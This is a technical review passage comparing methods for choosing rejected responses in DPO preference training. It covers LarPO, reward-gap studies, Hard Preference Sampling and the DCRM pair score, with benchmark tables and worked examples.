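The clearest result in favour of hard negatives comes from Jin and colleagues, who call their method LarPO. They gave Mathstral-7B, a maths model, three rounds of DPO on the GSM8K training questions. The chosen response was always a correct solution. The rejected response was one of four kinds, from easiest to hardest:

- a reply to a random UltraFeedback prompt, which has nothing to do with the question
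- a solution to a different GSM8K question
- a wrong solution to the right question, sampled at a temperature of 1
- a wrong solution to the right question, sampled at a temperature of 0.7

Accuracy on the GSM8K test questions rose with each step. Jin and colleagues assumed this order of hardness based on what the rejected text is about and how likely the model is to write it. They did not measure hardness directly.

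Only the last step compares two kinds of wrong attempt. In the 17 × 24 example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes 308 about 14,000 times as likely as 908, up from 800 times. The hardest kind therefore contains fewer rare errors and more of the errors the model makes most often. The earlier steps replace irrelevant text with real attempts at the question, which ordinary preference datasets already contain.

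A short calculation suggests why a model's own mistakes make useful negatives. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so if you average the gradient of the log-probability over the model's own samples, the result is zero. The average over its wrong answers must therefore point the opposite way from the average over its right ones. If $P$ is the model's total probability of writing a correct solution, then

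$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta P}{1-P}$$

Lowering the probability of the model's own wrong answers is, on average, the same as raising the total probability of a right one. This is exact only when the samples are fresh, drawn at a temperature of 1, and weighted equally. Lowering the probability of an off-topic reply has no such link to the right answer.

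Pan and colleagues use the same fact to argue that DPO sometimes amounts to little more than SFT. They kept a fixed set of high-quality chosen responses and drew the rejected ones from the current model throughout training. They prove that when beta is small, the gradient in this setup is close to that of SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7 on GSM8K, compared with 35.8 and 79.5 for SFT.

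The two arguments are compatible because Pan and colleagues did not check the samples. If the rejected responses include the model's good answers as well as its bad ones, the average push on the model cancels out. This doesn't happen when a checker keeps only the wrong answers, so much of the value of sampled negatives on maths problems probably comes from the checker.

Using a checker only to separate right solutions from wrong ones, without searching for hard negatives, still gives a moderate gain. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per question from a Mistral-7B model after SFT and paired a random right one with a random wrong one. DPO on these pairs raised accuracy from 76.8% to 79.9% on GSM8K and from 23.3% to 25.0% on MATH.

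### How a random wrong answer and a near miss can both be "hard"

Jin and colleagues call a randomly sampled wrong solution hard because they compare it with unrelated text. Someone who edits one digit of a correct solution also calls the result hard, but compared with other wrong solutions. The first judgment depends on how likely the model is to write the response, and the second on its edit distance from the correct solution.

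In the 17 × 24 example, 388 is hard in the first sense and 908 only in the second. The LarPO ranking is a reason to use 388 as the rejected response rather than an essay on the history of multiplication, but not to use a near miss such as 308 rather than 388, because the model might well write either wrong answer.

The full LarPO method uses "hard" in a third sense. For each prompt, the model writes ten answers at a tuned temperature, and a reward model ranks them. In one version, the top answer becomes the chosen response and the bottom three become the rejected ones. Jin and colleagues call these hard negatives because the model wrote them at a suitable temperature, but by reward gap they are the three easiest of the nine candidates.

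### Varying the reward gap in chat

Open-ended prompts have no checker, so researchers usually measure hardness there by the reward gap. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this gap. The team sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from four models and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring answer, the lowest-scoring one, and the answers closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then ran DPO on all 21 possible pairings for each model.

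The table shows only runs where the chosen response was the highest-scoring answer, so the rows differ only in the rejected response. The figures are length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. The base models had SFT on chat data before preference training.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
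| Two deviations below the mean | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| One below | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| Mean | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| One above | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| Two above | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |

The hardest negatives, meaning the rejected responses with rewards closest to the chosen response's, gave the worst result on every model. The best result always came from rejected responses that were poor but not the poorest.

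Xiao and colleagues found that the training loss barely fell when the two responses had almost the same score, and they infer that the model couldn't tell the responses apart. Pang and colleagues also found that DPO did worse on pairs with a small reward gap. The labels on such close pairs may also be unreliable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 200 answers is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, only 0.7 standard deviations above the rejected response in the last row.

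The lowest-scoring answers had the opposite problem. Xiao and colleagues think the run that used these answers overfitted, because it had the lowest training loss of the six they compared but gave worse answers on the test. The worst of 200 samples may often have a glaring fault that the model rarely produces, like the 908 in the multiplication example, but this is a guess because the paper does not describe the lowest-scoring answers.

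Their rule is therefore to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected response. For a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is less extreme than the two standard deviations that did best in the table.

With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1 on AlpacaEval 2 under this rule and 42.0 when the rejected response was the worst of all 400. The 49.1 is only slightly above the 48.2 that an earlier study reported for DPO with five samples per prompt. Xiao and colleagues saw no drop in scores on GSM8K and three other tests with known answers, but they built all their pairs from chat prompts, so this doesn't test hard negatives for maths.

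### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan and colleagues varied both the chosen and the rejected response. They collected answers from several sources to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and gave each prompt five answers ranked by quality: best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and averaged results over three random seeds.

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | IFEval | GSM8K |
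|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Changing the rejected response moved the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points when the chosen response was the best answer, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7 points when the rejected response was the worst answer. Neither choice made much difference on the two benchmarks with checkable answers.

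Harder negatives did not help here. Among pairs that used the best response as the chosen one, the "best over high" pairs had the smallest reward gap, and training on them gave the lowest score on all three benchmarks. But the differences were small, and on a second dataset with only 4,603 prompts, the AlpacaEval scores followed no clear order.

Improving the chosen response also widens its gap from the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 points on the reward model's scale, the AlpacaEval score rose by 0.8. In a similar comparison with better chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the score by 1.4. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly the same raised it by 7.1 to 8.7.

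Another of their experiments suggests that the rejected response can matter more than these figures imply. They started with pairs that were about the same as the "best over low" pairs, which score 34.5 on AlpacaEval. When 10% of the data had rejected responses sampled from the model being trained, the score rose to 39.4, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. The AlpacaEval gain is larger than the whole spread between the easiest and hardest rejected responses in the table, but it shrank to about two points when the chosen responses were poor. For chat, the probability that the model assigns to the rejected response may therefore be a better measure of hardness than the reward gap.

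These results don't settle the disagreement with Geng and colleagues over how much the quality of the chosen responses matters, because neither study shows where the other's data would fall on its own scale.

In their chat experiments with LarPO, Jin and colleagues used sampling temperature as the measure of hardness, training Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B on samples drawn at different temperatures. AlpacaEval 2 results improved as the temperature fell to about 1 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma, then worsened as it fell further. At very low temperatures, repeated samples are nearly identical, so the model learns little from comparing them. This is consistent with the poor results Xiao and colleagues got from their closest pairs. But the chosen and rejected responses came from the same samples, so changing the temperature changed both.

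LarPO achieved an average relative improvement of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but it used ten samples per prompt and, in most versions, a new loss. Its iterative DPO baseline used only two samples per prompt. The best of ten answers is usually better than the best of two, so part of the gain probably comes from better chosen responses rather than harder negatives.

### Weighting rejected responses by difficulty

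Instead of fixing the rejected response in advance, a developer can keep many candidates and favour the hard ones during training. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, do this with a method called Hard Preference Sampling. For each prompt, a language model writes up to 100 answers and a reward model scores them. The top answer is the chosen response. At each step, the method draws one of the others as the rejected response, with probability

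$$q(y_i)=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$. A rejected response is therefore hard if its score is close to the chosen one's. The constant $\gamma$ plays the same part as the concentration parameter of Robinson and colleagues in contrastive learning, but it acts on reward scores instead of similarities between embeddings.

If three rejected answers score 1, 0.5 and 0, the method draws them with probabilities of 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 at $\gamma=5$. At $\gamma=0$ they are equally likely, and at $\gamma=-5$ the probabilities reverse. Zou and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 in steps during training, so the negatives are mostly easy at first and mostly hard later.

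The loss is a softmax over the chosen response and the rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{r_\theta(y^+)}}{e^{r_\theta(y^+)}+N\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)}\big]}$$

Here $r_\theta(y)$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability of answer $y$ since training began, and $N$ is the number of rejected answers. With a single sampled answer, the loss is the DPO loss with $\log N$ subtracted from the margin. For $N=99$, a pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.99 instead of DPO's 0.5.

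Zou and colleagues support the method with two theoretical claims. The first is an upper bound on the distance between the trained model's parameters and the ideal ones. With $m$ prompts and $n$ responses to each, the bound is proportional to $n/\sqrt{m}$, compared with $n^2/\sqrt{m}$ for the Plackett-Luce loss, which trains on the full ranking of the responses. Because this compares only upper bounds, it doesn't prove that the method's actual error is smaller. It also doesn't cover ordinary DPO on pairs.

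They also claim that, as $\gamma$ grows without limit, training maximises the gap in $r_\theta$ between the chosen response and its closest competitor. This is desirable only if the competitor is worse. Among many samples from a good model, the second-best answer may be just as good as the best, and pairing the two gave the worst results in the experiment of Xiao and colleagues.

The next table compares the method with DPO on two datasets of helpfulness and safety preferences. Training started from a Llama-3-8B model after SFT. BLEU measures word overlap with the preferred answer, and the reward comes from a separate reward model. The last column for each dataset shows how much more the log-probability rose for the preferred response than for the less preferred one.

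| Training | HH-RLHF: BLEU | Reward | Gap | PKU-SafeRLHF: BLEU | Reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.220 | 0.425 | n/a | 0.294 | 0.406 | n/a |
| DPO | 0.230 | 0.431 | 0.349 | 0.306 | 0.417 | −5.441 |
| DPO with hard sampling | 0.232 | 0.430 | 2.723 | 0.306 | 0.407 | −5.359 |

Hard sampling widened the gap on HH-RLHF but barely changed answer quality on the other two measures. Zou and colleagues interpret a wider gap as fewer harmful outputs, but the gap only compares the probabilities of two given texts. On PKU-SafeRLHF it was negative for both methods, meaning the less preferred responses became more likely relative to the preferred ones. If the training code kept the factor $N$, the extra push from $\log N$ could also account for some of the wider gap. The gap on HH-RLHF grew from 0.600 with 5 responses per prompt to 2.723 with 100, which is as consistent with this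 explanation as with a benefit from harder negatives.

Human ratings support the method a little more. Twenty raters scored answers to 30 prompts from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.93 with hard sampling, 3.82 with DPO and 3.63 with SFT alone. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, hard sampling beat DPO in 59% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, lost in 14% and tied in the rest.

The DPO baseline used the lowest-ranked answer as the rejected response. Xiao and colleagues found that almost any less extreme choice works better on Llama-3-8B, so the ratings may reflect how poorly the easiest negatives work rather than how well the hardest ones do.

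### DCRM, a ratio of wanted to total difference

The score for pairs that Huang and Goyal propose is called DCRM (distance-calibrated reward margin):

$$\text{DCRM}(y^+,y^-)=\frac{\sigma(r^+-r^-)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two responses' reward scores, $e$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p$ is their log-probability difference under the reference model. The numerator estimates the wanted difference and the denominator the total difference.

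The table compares a near miss (408 against 308), an ordinary pair of separately written answers, and the absurd error 908. The near miss has an invented reward gap of 1. The ordinary pair has a reward gap of 3 and distances typical of Huang and Goyal's data.

| Pair | Reward gap | $e$ | $p$ | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 over 308 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.052 |
| 408 over 908 | 1 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.021 |
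| Two separate answers | 3 | 430 | 30 | 0.001 |

The near miss scores about 53 times as high as the ordinary pair. No reward gap could raise the ordinary pair's score to match, because the numerator never exceeds 0.5. The score also ranks the plausible error above the absurd one.

Huang and Goyal tested DCRM by sampling five answers per prompt and choosing either the pair with the largest reward gap or the pair with the highest DCRM. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's own answers, choosing by DCRM reduced the average edit distance from 427 to 370 tokens and slightly lowered the reward gap. The AlpacaEval win rate was 22.36% when choosing by reward gap and 22.41% when choosing by DCRM. LLaMA-3.2-1B gained from choosing by DCRM on all three datasets they rebuilt.

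### Does DCRM reconcile the results?

DCRM can explain several of these findings. A reply to an unrelated prompt is far from the correct solution in wording and probability, so it scores low despite its large reward gap. A wrong attempt at the right question is usually closer. If the temperature is very low or both responses come from the top of the ranking, the reward gap and the score both fall almost to zero. The worst of 200 answers could also score lower than a moderately bad one if it is odd enough to increase the distance in the denominator, although Xiao and colleagues did not report these distances.

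The score doesn't account for the absolute quality of the chosen response, the factor Pan and colleagues considered most important. If the distances are the same, a pair of answers rated 9 and 8 out of 10 gets the same score as a pair rated 4 and 3. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed their APO losses around this distinction.

Another difficulty is that the measures are correlated with one another in Huang and Goyal's data. Across their trained models, improvement on AlpacaEval correlated at −0.51 with edit distance, −0.55 with the log-probability difference and 0.43 with the reward gap. The datasets with the highest DCRM often contained the model's own samples. Those samples may help because they are on-policy, as Pan and colleagues' 10% experiment suggests, and just happen to be close too. A correlation across datasets can't show whether the improvement comes from closeness or from being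 on-policy.

It also doesn't show that the score works for near misses. The average edit distance in the datasets it describes was never below 339 tokens. At an edit distance of one token, the score is very sensitive to errors in the reward model. Suppose someone replaces a word with a synonym, which changes the log-probability by 0.5, and the reward model wrongly prefers one version by 0.1. The score is 0.025/2.5, or 0.01, ten times the score of the two separate answers in the table, even though one of those answers is much better than the other. If a developer ranked a mixture of edited and ordinary pairs by DCRM, the top of the list could fill up with false negatives.

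Edit distance also ignores where the edit occurs, which affects displacement. Huang and Goyal trained on general prompts and evaluated their models on chat benchmarks, so the score remains untested on maths pairs like those of Jin and colleagues. A more direct test would use one set of correct solutions as the chosen responses and compare three kinds of rejected response: solutions with a one-digit error, the model's own wrong solutions, and unrelated text. The loss and the number of pairs would be the same for all three.
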